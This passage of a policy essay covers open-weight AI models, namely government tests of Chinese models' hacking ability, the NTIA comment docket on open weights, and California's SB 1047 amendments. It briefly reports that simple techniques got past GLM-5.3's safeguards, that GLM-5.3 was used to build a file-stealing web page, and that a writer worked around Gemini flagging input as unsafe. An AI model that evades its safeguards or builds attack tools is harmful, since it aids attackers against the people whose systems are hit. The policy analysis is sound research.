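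The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI put the cost of a long run on the simulated networks at about $85 for Opus 4.5, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4-Pro. Someone who can make about seventy attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5 may not need the better model. Measuring the gap between the models in months leaves out this difference in price.

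Other tests gave similar results. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6 at cyber tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier put the gap in general ability at four to eight months, using outside data. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, soon replaced GLM-5.2 as the leading open model, outperforming it in CAISI's tests.

AISI described the gap as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to repair their systems before criminals get similar models without the safeguards. It declined to predict whether open models would repeat the jump in hacking ability it saw in April 2026 in two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

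### GLM-5.3

In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find software flaws. At first the company gave only selected security partners access to it, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This resembled the staged release that Seger and colleagues had recommended, but Z.ai published the weights within weeks. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai said it had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work.

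On 29 September Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), which reported that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete, working attacks by itself. In April Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and had given it to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of the simulated tests but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 gave malicious actors significantly more capability, but noted that defenders could use it too.

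*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a post by a blogger who usually argues for running models at home, reports close scores for GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview. When the models had to turn known bugs in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into full attacks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On 100 tasks drawn from open source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4 percent and Mythos Preview in 6 percent. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both scored zero on those tasks, which fits the earlier findings that the two models were about equal.

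Mythos Preview had appeared in April, so on these tests the open model was four to five months behind, within AISI's range. The comparison is close to what Kapoor and colleagues had asked for, because it sets an open model against a closed one and tests whether the closed model's safeguards work. It also undermines an assumption behind their low estimate in 2024, that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Trusted defenders had better access between April and August, but after that anyone with enough hardware had roughly the same access.

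Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit if customers became afraid of open ones. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) notes the commercial interests at stake and contrasts the caution of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wanted more American open models. *a year to fix security*, a software developer's post on jyn.dev, makes the same point about Anthropic's motive but agrees with the warning.

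Tests by other organizations support the main finding about capability. On 17 September, twelve days before Anthropic's report, CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In October the security firm Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had seen from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

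Whether the release has done much harm is less clear. In April Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in his newsletter and podcast, *Interconnects*, argued that the alarm over a possible open version of Mythos lumped too many separate unknowns together. He treated the warnings as a prediction that events could prove wrong. In the autumn, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, he wrote that there was "little public evidence that much has changed", and that even an accidental release of Mythos itself would have been more or less fine.

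Then came a rush of serious vulnerability disclosures nicknamed "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He still thought people underestimated the gap between finding a flaw and doing damage. The research group Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page.

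The quiet September is weak evidence of safety, because victims can take months to discover a break-in. The many disclosures in October are also weak evidence of danger, because many of the people finding flaws are defenders, and the number of disclosures does not show which model they used.

Z.ai defended the release by arguing, according to Baptista and Chen, that developers of open source software and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed companies should not control them. Elizabeth Seger, by then at the Tony Blair Institute, similarly said in October 2026 that the clearest argument for open models was that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Her 2023 paper had already counted decentralised control among the benefits of openness. But better tests of hacking ability cannot measure the value of that benefit, and Kapoor and colleagues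 had acknowledged that their six steps offered no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its added risk.

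## Comments to the US government on open weights

Andreessen Horowitz and Mozilla disagreed about President Biden's executive order of October 2023, but both could argue their case in detail in a public consultation it required. Section 4.6 directed the Commerce Department, through the head of NTIA, to consult the public on open weights and report to the president. On 21 February 2024, NTIA (2024) announced a request for comment, a list of questions that a US agency invites anyone to answer. NTIA's notice (2024) appeared in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, on 26 February and set a comment deadline of 27 March.

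### What NTIA asked

The order covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning models that have at least tens of billions of weights, are useful for many purposes, and perform very well, or could easily be made to, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. This definition excluded most of the image generators used to make the fake sexual pictures that Kapoor and colleagues thought it was too late to contain, but NTIA said it was also interested in smaller models.

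The full request, NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, has nine groups of questions. NTIA asked what "open" and "widely available" should mean, including whether weights count as widely available once 10,000 organisations have them, or a million. It also asked how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, what benefits open weights have for competition, research and safety, and what effect publishing the training data along with the weights has. Other questions were whether anyone could regain control of weights after their release, whether sites such as Hugging Face should refuse to host some models, and whether the order's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations was a useful guide to danger.

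In its request for comment, NTIA asked how the risks of open models compare with those of closed models and of other software and information sources. Marginal risk is based on the same comparison, so the agency was already thinking in those terms before the comments arrived. The request's footnotes cite Bommasani's Stanford brief and the 2023 paper by Seger and colleagues, though they cite the latter for the benefits of openness.

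The US Chamber of Commerce, a large business lobby, joined other associations in asking NTIA for another 60 days to comment, but NTIA refused. The Chamber complained in its filing that businesses could therefore give only limited feedback (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2024). NTIA still received 332 written comments, according to the count it published on 5 April (NTIA, 2024).

### A letter signed by left and right

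Two days before the deadline, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital civil liberties group, sent Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo a joint letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). Twenty-three organisations and 24 academics signed it. The signatories included the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the National Fair Housing Alliance, as well as the free-market R Street Institute and Chamber of Progress, a trade group for technology companies. R Street Institute (2024) republished the text on its site and called it a coalition letter.

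The signers went further than the signers of Mozilla's October statement. They agreed that open models bring large benefits, that policy should rest on clear evidence of marginal risk, and that the government should answer specific risks with narrow measures, such as enforcing civil rights and consumer law. They conceded that openness is not always beneficial, and said they feared export controls on weights.

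Export controls were a real possibility. Another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, decides which technologies need an export licence. Its head, Alan Estevez, had said in December 2023 that he had a team working on what to do about large language models. The signers sent Estevez a copy. They also asked that agencies responsible for competition, civil rights and science, and not only the national security agencies, have a say in any decision, and sent copies to the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

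The signers based their legal argument on two court cases about the US government's restrictions on exporting strong encryption in the 1990s. In *Bernstein* and *Junger*, federal judges held that the First Amendment gives source code some protection because it is a way of exchanging ideas. If the same is true of weights, the government would need a strong justification for stopping anyone from publishing them. The precedent is limited because, as the signers noted, the court in one of the cases withdrew its ruling when it agreed to rehear the case. Both rulings also concerned code that programmers write and read, and a court might not give the same protection to weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can read.

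No company that sells AI models signed. Joelle Pineau signed as a McGill University academic, though Mozilla's October list had given her affiliation as Meta. Mozilla presented the issue partly as a matter of national advantage, warning that badly designed policy could jeopardise American leadership in AI.

### What the signers asked for separately

Many of the signers also sent their own comments. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) described a little-discussed drawback of closed models. In its interviews, people who build products on AI models complained that companies keep changing their closed models and terms of service, which makes it hard to keep a product stable or honour a contract with a client.

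The center was also more candid than most about the mixed effects of openness on competition. It said Google's open source phone system and browser gave other companies a way to challenge Apple and Microsoft but also made Google more powerful. It still thought the market would have been more concentrated without them. The same could be true of Meta and Llama, though the center did not make that comparison.

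The Open Source Initiative (2024) asked the government to encourage open source AI "to the greatest extent possible" and to work with groups like itself on a single definition. It wanted as few limits as practical on how people may use a model, which put it at odds with companies that call a model open but forbid some uses. Like the joint letter's signers, it admitted that openness does not make a system ethical or safe.

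Four of the seven observations in the Open Source Initiative's filing repeat sentences from the joint letter almost word for word. The group had signed the letter and cited it, so the repetition was not improper. But counting the two filings as independent judgements would count their shared arguments twice.

In a filing published by the ACLU (2024), a coalition of civil, human and technology rights organisations argued that access to data, code and weights can increase the transparency of models that affect people's rights and safety. New America, a Washington think tank, was more worried about the power of a few companies. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, which briefly summarises 31 filings, New America's comment (Trivedi and Meysenburg, 2024) asked agencies to work together so that open models could offset a trend towards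 dominant closed systems.

In Stanford HAI's *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (2024), scholars from Stanford, Princeton and other institutions repeated the argument several of them had made in a paper the month before. They asked policymakers to amplify the benefits of open models and further assess the size of their marginal risks.

### Hugging Face's conditions

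Hugging Face hosts open models, so rules against them would damage its business, but it gave one of the most precise accounts of when open weights would be more dangerous than an API. It argued that AI must first make an attack worse, by opening a new line of attack or making an old one cheaper, for someone who could not build a specialised tool. Open weights would then be worse than an API only if the attacker needs a kind of fine-tuning that the API does not offer, software can recognise the output as harmful, and the API's safeguards withstand simple tricks.

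The last two conditions are about whether a closed developer's control prevents misuse. If a company's filter cannot distinguish malware from ordinary code, its API will let malware through, and keeping the weights private will have achieved little. This was a good argument in 2024, because users often got past the refusals of closed models. It is weaker now for cyberattacks, because the safeguards on Claude models held in Anthropic's 2026 tests.

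Hugging Face thought the most serious current harm was sexual imagery made without consent. It pointed out that the models responsible were far too small to meet the government's definition, and that someone with moderate resources could train one from scratch. It therefore wanted policy to target harmful uses and to set guidelines for all models, open or closed. It also wanted NTIA to look beyond weights to datasets and how developers train and deploy models.

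### Business groups, investors and free-market institutes

The Chamber of Commerce, which does not often share an argument with civil rights groups, also asked NTIA to focus on marginal risk. It wanted decisions based on "sound science" and not on "unsubstantiated concerns" that open models increase risk, citing the paper by Kapoor and colleagues in a footnote. The Chamber overstated their case, since they had found that open image models were already doing harm. It also said that companies can have valid reasons not to release code, data or weights.

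The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank that favours light regulation, opposed any restrictions on open models. Like the joint letter's signers, it drew on the history of encryption, but to make a practical argument rather than a constitutional one. It argued that restrictions would fail to reduce the risk, slow innovation and make the United States less competitive. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, titled its filing *AI model openness is a question for the market, not regulators* (2024). It wanted the government to work with industry on ways of detecting AI output and evaluating models.

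According to the Open Source Initiative's summaries, Meta told NTIA that the spread of American open models served the national interest. Andreessen Horowitz repeated the bootlegger argument, telling the agency to be wary of general claims about the dangers of open models, especially from AI companies trying to insulate themselves from competition.

Databricks, which sells data and AI services to businesses and had just trained an open model, went further than most. It wanted the government to allow open weights "even at the frontier level" and to regulate the companies that deploy models in high-risk settings.

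### The companies that sold closed models

OpenAI and Google did not ask for a ban on open models in their comments, although Andreessen's theory implies that companies with closed models would seek restrictions on open ones. The two companies' filings differ in important ways.

OpenAI (2024) wrote that the best American AI industry would include both open weights and products offered through an API. In support of the API, it wrote that it and Microsoft had recently found that hackers working for foreign governments were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had cut off their operations. It could not have done this if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines.

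OpenAI wanted developers to assess catastrophic risk in models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to make, whether or not they planned to publish the weights. It wanted no such assessments for cheaper models, because the tests could take a large part of a small developer's budget and the risk looked low. The proposal would not have burdened most startups or universities.

The assessments would still have been harder for an open model to pass than for a closed one of equal ability. OpenAI wrote that testers should try modifying a model as a malicious user might, including by fine-tuning, and that its developer could not count on safeguards that users can remove. Under OpenAI's own rules at the time, it would not deploy a model it rated "High" for risk unless safeguards brought the rating down to "Medium". A closed model can meet that rule with filters and monitoring. For an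 open model, the risk has to be reduced in the outside world, and OpenAI suggested warning the operators of critical infrastructure early and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

In its *Response to Request for Comment* (2024), Google described openness as a spectrum and judged that the benefits of many open models still far outweighed the risks. But it said a future class of models might require "a presumption against the open release of their weights". Its example of a dangerous capability was speeding up the development of hacking tools. It suggested that developers might have to offer their most capable models through an API for an extended period without a major safety incident before they could publish the weights.

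The suggestion suited Google, which already kept its strongest model, Gemini, behind an API and published the smaller Gemma models. Meta, which published its best model immediately, would have had to change its whole approach. But the suggestion was also close to the staged release that Seger and colleagues had recommended, and the example of hacking tools turned out to be apt. Google may have been acting on a commercial motive, a reasonable forecast, or both.

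Dean Ball, a policy writer who studied the whole docket, reported that Anthropic, like OpenAI and Google, acknowledged the great value of open source AI and did not support restricting it. His description leaves out Google's presumption against publishing some future weights, so he may have oversimplified Anthropic's position too.

### The call to keep some weights private

In its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risk, made two recommendations that the other filings described here did not. It said the government should get better at predicting when highly capable AI will arrive and should prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

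The two requests depend on each other. If nobody can recall weights, a government that wants to stop a dangerous release has to know in advance that the model is dangerous. With a poor forecast, it will either hold back harmless models or act too late. Google and the Center for AI Policy both worried about models that did not yet exist and thought some of them should stay closed. They differed on who should decide. Google wanted companies, governments and civil society to develop guidelines jointly, while the center wanted prevention.

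Some groups with similar concerns were more torn. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, asked for official risk categories, including one for unacceptable risk, and for thresholds linked to test results. But according to the Open Source Initiative's summary, The Future Society also worried that overly strict policies would concentrate the market, making the industry less transparent and less safe.

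### Arguments that crossed group lines

The table lists arguments that organisations with different interests made to NTIA.

| Argument | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Judge open models by their marginal risk | Joint letter, Stanford and Princeton scholars, U.S. Chamber of Commerce, AI Alliance, Databricks |
| Past controls on encryption are a warning | Joint letter, Center for Data Innovation |
| Computing power or size is a poor guide to danger | Joint letter, U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Google |
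| Open models limit the power of a few companies | New America, Center for Democracy & Technology, Andreessen Horowitz, The Future Society |
| Openness helps outsiders find discrimination and other harms | ACLU's coalition, Open Source Initiative, joint letter |
| Responsibility should fall mainly on whoever deploys a model | Google, Databricks |
| Some future weights may have to stay private | Google, Center for AI Policy |

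The marginal risk argument had the widest appeal, for different reasons. The scholars wanted research, the civil rights groups wanted regulators to focus on harms that were already happening, and the Chamber wanted less regulation. All of them could ask for evidence first, because in March 2024 there was little evidence of serious added harm from open language models. Their agreement did not cover what they would do if that evidence appeared.

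New America and Andreessen Horowitz both opposed a market run by a few closed companies, but they have different ideas of a fair market. New America is a think tank that worries about corporate power in general, while Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups and in OpenAI.

Google and the Chamber agreed with the civil society groups about computing power. The joint letter's signers wanted better proxies for risk than training computation alone. OpenAI's cost threshold seems to conflict with that view, since expensive models are mostly those that used a lot of computing power. But a threshold can be a poor measure of how dangerous a model is and still be an easy way to exempt small developers.

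### Ball's count

In Hyperdimensional's *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support*, Dean Ball, who later helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, described how he tried to measure the balance of opinion in the docket. He gave all 332 comments, more than half a million words, to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in a single prompt. Gemini at first flagged the comments as unsafe, and he had to work around this. He also gave them to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in long sections, because it could not take in so much text at once. The work took about an hour.

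Both models estimated that roughly 80 percent of the comments were broadly in favour of open models. Ball's own impression was nearer 70 percent, and he thought ambiguous filings might explain the difference of about 33 comments out of 332. A minority wanted bans or severe restrictions, and almost all the organisations in that minority were AI safety non-profits. The National Association of Manufacturers and the left-leaning Center for American Progress were on the other side.

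The percentages are rough. Ball did not check the models' classification against the comments, so the only test of the 80 percent figure is his own impression, which was lower. Agreement between the two language models is weak evidence that the figure is right, because both may misread a hedged filing in the same way. Ball had also taken part in the debate. He had sent NTIA a comment, and the same post promoted an article he had written against SB 1047. He did, however, report his lower estimate alongside the models' figure.

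How he divided the camps matters more than the error in the percentage. Many commenters thought the most capable models should be closed at first and open later, and he counted them as supporters. Their position is close to Google's suggestion and to staged release. Counting these commenters as favoring restrictions would lower the percentage.

The commenters were also not a representative sample. People write to agencies when they have something to lose or when doing so is their job, and in 2024 many more organisations depended on open models than worked on catastrophic risk. Ball acknowledged that he was describing only those who had sent comments. He still concluded that openness should be the default and that safety advocates should bear the burden of proof. The count does not establish that, but it is good evidence that safety groups asking for restrictions had very few allies in this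 docket. That claim does not depend on the exact percentage, and the filings from business, civil rights and open source groups are consistent with it.

Many supporters of open models asked for "appropriate safeguards". Ball, a supporter himself, thought this was often a way to avoid admitting a trade-off, because nobody can enforce safeguards on published weights. He would have preferred his allies to say that the benefits were worth the risks. The Center for AI Policy could have agreed with him about the safeguards and the trade-off, but not that the benefits were worth the risks.

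### The July 2024 report

NTIA published its report to the president on 30 July 2024. It considered restricting open weights, accepting or promoting them, or monitoring the evidence while preparing to act. It chose the last option, which let developers keep publishing weights. NTIA found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

The agency recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and act on it if necessary. The government would collect evidence on both open and closed models through research, audit standards and, where appropriate, compulsory audits. To evaluate the evidence, officials would agree in advance on danger signs and measure how far open models lagged behind closed ones. Acting could mean restricting access to a model's weights.

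NTIA adopted marginal risk as its standard, as the scholars, the Chamber and the civil society groups had wanted. It also accepted the main worry of Seger, the Center for AI Policy and others, that evidence justifying a restriction might appear only after someone had released a model with the dangerous ability.

Measuring how far open models lag behind closed ones was meant to help the government anticipate what open models would do next. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute measured the lag in hacking ability and found it was a matter of months. The plan also assumed that Washington would have power over the developer, but by then the leading open models were Chinese.

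NTIA wrote that its findings drew largely on the comments and on meetings with outside experts, but this does not show that the comments changed its mind. Its February request had already asked commenters to compare open and closed models, and the comments it received in March may have supported a conclusion it was already inclined to reach.

### The 2025 consultation

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. This removed the legal basis for the process NTIA had advised on less than six months earlier. In February the White House asked for comments on its own AI plan and received more than 10,000, about thirty times as many as NTIA had. The resulting AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open-source and open-weight models.

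The larger number is a poor measure of interest in open weights, because the question was much broader and many commenters wrote about chips, energy, jobs or copyright. The Center for AI Policy submitted a list of items for the plan, as it had submitted its two recommendations to NTIA.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two nearly identical comments, one by an artist in the animation industry and the other by a small business owner. Both complain that OpenAI and Google want special treatment under copyright law. The two companies had asked for such treatment in their comments on the Action Plan, so the letters probably come from that consultation. A campaign like this can produce a very large docket even if no commenter has a view on open weights.

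### Who brought evidence

Tran and colleagues at the University of Washington studied what evidence commenters give to regulators. They were testing the fear that, in AI policy, companies will capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical information that only the companies have. They gathered all 13,698 comments from 40 dockets on AI and removed duplicates, attachments and comments shorter than two pages, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract every citation and checked the results against 101 comments that people had marked up by hand.

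Longer comments cite more sources, so the researchers compared comments of equal length. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Trade associations cited 1.67 times as many, civil society groups 2.32 times and universities 2.40 times, so the last two groups each cited nine or ten. The gap between universities and businesses was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often.

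Companies did not overwhelm the regulators with information in these comments. Tran and colleagues saw a conflict between these results and the industry's demands for evidence-based policy, since the companies making those demands supplied less evidence than any other group except individuals. They also noted that companies have other ways to influence policy, including lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress, which a study of comments does not capture.

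Citations are only a rough measure of evidence. The researchers did not examine how commenters used their sources, so a footnote to a paper that contradicts the claim counts as much as one that supports it. The Chamber's link to Kapoor and colleagues, for example, would count in full. The researchers also could not tell whether the citations affected what an agency did. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it had made no change to the binding text.

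The NTIA docket is almost certainly among the 40 dockets studied. The researchers searched for "Open Weight Model" and "Open Model Weights", among other terms, and kept only dockets that had led to a government response, as NTIA's had. But they do not list the dockets or give results for each one, so their ratios describe comments on AI in general.

Averages can hide large differences between individual filings to NTIA. The Chamber's filing, which asked for sound science, had nine footnotes, two of which lead to research. Hugging Face, also a business, had more than 120 footnotes by the end of the fifth of the nine groups of questions. The study also found that 38 commenters, including universities, non-profits and companies, made more than half of all self-citations. Google's filing illustrates this pattern, with ten of its first seventeen footnotes pointing to Google's own products, papers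 or terms of use.

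## The wording of SB 1047 and of the bills that followed

Commenters to NTIA could ask for "appropriate safeguards" without deciding who should pay when a criminal misuses a published model, but Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had to decide this in California's SB 1047. He introduced the bill on 7 February 2024 and amended it repeatedly until the legislature passed it on 28 and 29 August. Several of his amendments dealt with models already outside their developer's control, because open source developers thought the bill's treatment of those models would hurt them.

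No version banned open weights. The February text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), defines "open-source" models but uses the definition only to set up an advisory committee. Open developers worried about the general duties. The developer of a very large model had to test it, protect it, and withhold it if there was an unreasonable risk that someone would use it, or a model derived from it, to cause a "critical harm". A company that publishes weights has to make that judgement once, for every future user. Critical harms were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes a model commits on its own, or something equally grave.

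### Computing power and cost

In February the bill covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and any model likely to perform about as well as one trained with that many operations in 2024. Because training methods improve, a small laboratory might eventually have matched that performance for far less money and come under the bill.

Wiener dropped the performance test. The 5 June text, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said, according to Transformer. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model with a little over a third of the threshold computing power, so the bill would not have covered the best American open model of that summer, and the dispute was about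 the next generation of models.

### The shutdown duty

The February text required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a covered model, unless they could certify in advance that it would be safe. A full shutdown meant stopping the model, with all its copies and derivatives, on every computer in the control or possession of "a person". If that person was the developer, a company that had published its weights needed only to stop the model on its own computers, but if it was anyone, the company could not comply. *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, from the industry group AI Alliance, took the broader reading and complained that nobody had explained how a shutdown could reach a model that strangers had downloaded.

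Wiener (2024), in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, replied on 20 May that the duty ended once a developer had open sourced the model, and called the provision friendlier to open developers than to closed ones. The June text replaced "a person" with the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. It also excluded models offered under a licence that anyone can accept without negotiation, which is usually true of open licences. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), limited the duty to training and to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer".

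These amendments met the objection about downloaded copies, but a related duty on cloud companies survived. When a customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model, the cloud company would have had to be able to shut down the machines that customer used to train or run models. Cloud companies could therefore still have shut down open-weight models running on rented hardware at that scale.

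### When a stranger retrains the model

Suppose a company uses $200 million and 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model, then publishes the weights. A stranger spends $50,000 on fine-tuning that removes the model's refusals and improves its knowledge of power stations, then uses the model to cause $600 million of damage to the electricity grid. The stranger has broken other laws regardless of SB 1047. The bill would affect whether California's attorney general, who would enforce it, could also take legal action against the company.

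Under the February text, every modified copy was a "derivative model", however much the stranger had changed it, and the duties stayed with the original developer. The company could have escaped most of them by certifying that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. But this included capabilities that appeared only after outside experts had retrained the model, so the company would have had to vouch for modified versions too. Without the certification, it would have needed reasonable safeguards to stop anyone from using a derivative to cause a critical harm. It would also have had to review them periodically so that users could not remove or bypass them, which nobody can achieve with published weights. The company would probably have been responsible, and a court could have awarded damages, ordered it to delete the model, and fined it up to 10 percent of the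 development cost excluding labour, or $20 million here.

Wiener softened the standard in June. The company now had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model was safe, which the amended text defined as less than full or practical certainty. A copy also no longer counted as a derivative if fine-tuning it took more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original. In the example, that much computing power would cost about $50 million, a thousand times what the stranger spent, so the company would still have been responsible for the copy.

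Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, showed that the 25 percent rule was far from normal practice. Jeremy Howard is a machine learning researcher who helped develop the now standard method of training a general language model and then fine-tuning it. His example was Dolphin, a version of the Chinese model Qwen 2 whose fine-tuning took about 0.03 percent as long as the original training. Dolphin's answers described the detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, while Qwen 2's had called the camps a lie. The rule would have protected a developer from the consequences of an overhaul that used a lot of computing, but people can remove safeguards with very little.

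The June text also left a gap. If the stranger had spent $60 million, the copy would no longer have been the company's derivative, but it was unclear whether the stranger, having spent less than $100 million, would have become the developer of a covered model. By July a fixed limit of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations had replaced the 25 percent rule, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). The August text closed the gap. Anyone who used at least that much computing power to fine-tune a covered model, and spent more than $10 million doing so, would be a developer with their own duties.

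In August Wiener also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law, and limited responsibility to harms that a model "caused or materially enabled". In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the bill's co-sponsor, Calvin explained that under the second change the original developer would not be responsible if a malicious person could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch. This limit would not have helped the company in the example, because nobody can train such a model for $50,000. The attorney general would still have had to show that the company had been careless, and the company could have pointed to its testing and to how its precautions compared with its rivals'.

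The table shows who would have answered under the bill in each version.

| Version | Stranger spends $50,000 | Stranger spends $60 million |
|---|---|---|
| February | The company, unless it had reasonably certified the model as safe | The same |
| June | The company, unless it had given reasonable assurance that the model was safe | Probably not the company; unclear whether the stranger had duties |
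| August | The company, if it was careless and its model materially enabled the harm | Mainly the stranger, as developer of a new covered model |

The August text, however, counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Under a literal reading, the stranger's $50,000 version was not a derivative. This looks like a drafting error. Calvin and Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* both described the $10 million line as protection for people who fine-tune models, and neither suggested that it freed the original developer from responsibility. The attorney general could still have argued that the original model had materially enabled the harm, but the company would have had a reasonable defense.

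### Which harms counted as new

Wiener told the AI community that his focus was on marginal risk and credited the idea to researchers at Stanford and Princeton. The bill had a version of it from the beginning. The February text treated a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model. The final text excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Calvin gave the example of obscure virology papers that only an expert could combine into a recipe for a weapon. The exclusion would not apply to a model that did this for a user, even though the papers were public.

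Other covered models and their derivatives did not count as "elsewhere", so, at least among the largest models, a developer could not have defended a release by pointing out that a rival's equally dangerous weights were already online.

### Releasing a model and deploying it

Howard mainly objected to regulating models at all. He distinguished releasing a model, which means giving other people its weights and code, from deploying it, which means building and running a system that uses them, such as ChatGPT. He argued that weights are a list of numbers and do no harm until somebody connects them to inputs and outputs. He also argued that nobody can guarantee the safety of a model outside a system, because whoever has it can retrain it in a few hours. A duty to show that a model is safe before release would therefore block open release of any model above the threshold. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic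 would lose little, since they deployed their best models without releasing them.

He proposed that the bill cover only deployed systems, including those a company uses internally. A system would be covered if training its models had together taken more computing power than the threshold. He also thought the bill's definition of an AI model, which referred to outputs that influence "physical or virtual environments", might miss models that had learned only to predict the next word. That reading seems strained, and the final text kept nearly the same words. Wiener defended the definition, saying both houses had agreed on it in consultation with EU officials.

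Two days later, in *The definition of ‘Artificial Intelligence’ in SB 1047 was actually meant for systems*, Howard (2024) admitted that his change would only stop well-meaning people from doing harm by accident, and would not stop someone who meant to do harm. He thought politicians had to choose between restricting powerful models to a few large companies and letting both good and bad people have them, and he complained that no sponsor of the bill had faced this choice openly.

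Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues (2024), academic supporters of the bill, pointed to the same weakness in *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*. They asked what the "application" is when a criminal with no regard for the law uses a model to inflict massive damage, and they wanted the cost to fall on whoever was best placed to prevent the harm. Wiener answered that developers had to reduce the risk, not remove it, and that a developer whose tests found no extreme danger would be "in the clear".

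Howard's argument was strongest against the February text. The "reasonable care" standard did not require a guarantee, so it mattered less that a guarantee is impossible, and a company could have published a very large model that tested as safe even after retraining. But he was right about the effect on models that tested as dangerous, because reasonable care would have meant keeping their weights private. Russell and colleagues mostly agreed with him about this effect but, unlike him, thought it desirable. They expected liability to discourage open release "in cases where the risks are real and unreasonable".

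Howard also predicted that open development would leave California and that Americans would come to depend on Chinese models. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, answered that moving would not help a company, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state. That deals with a company that moves to Texas, but it is a weaker answer about a Chinese laboratory with no Californian customers.

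### The regulator

The February bill proposed a Frontier Model Division within the state's Department of Technology. The division would review developers' certifications, issue safety guidance, advise the attorney general on violations and charge fees to cover its costs. It would also appoint the open source advisory committee, which would consider tax credits for open models too small for the bill to cover.

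A July analysis by a California State Assembly committee proposed putting the division under a new Board of Frontier Models and letting it update the definition of a covered model from 2027. Open source developers disliked this flexibility. AI researcher Andrew Ng objected in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* that the regulator could change the fine-tuning threshold, so people who adapted open models could not be sure of staying below it.

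Wiener removed the division from the bill in August and gave its main tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency. The agency could still change the computing thresholds, but not the $100 million and $10 million cost minimums, which would rise only with inflation. This largely met Ng's objection, since no regulator could have imposed duties on someone who spent $1 million on fine-tuning.

The board remained, with nine members instead of five, and had to approve the agency's rules. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an archived copy of the final text, reserves one seat for "a member of the open-source community", appointed by the governor. Members could have no financial interest in a company the board regulated, which would have excluded a Meta employee from that seat but not somebody from a small non-profit.

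### What the amendments left

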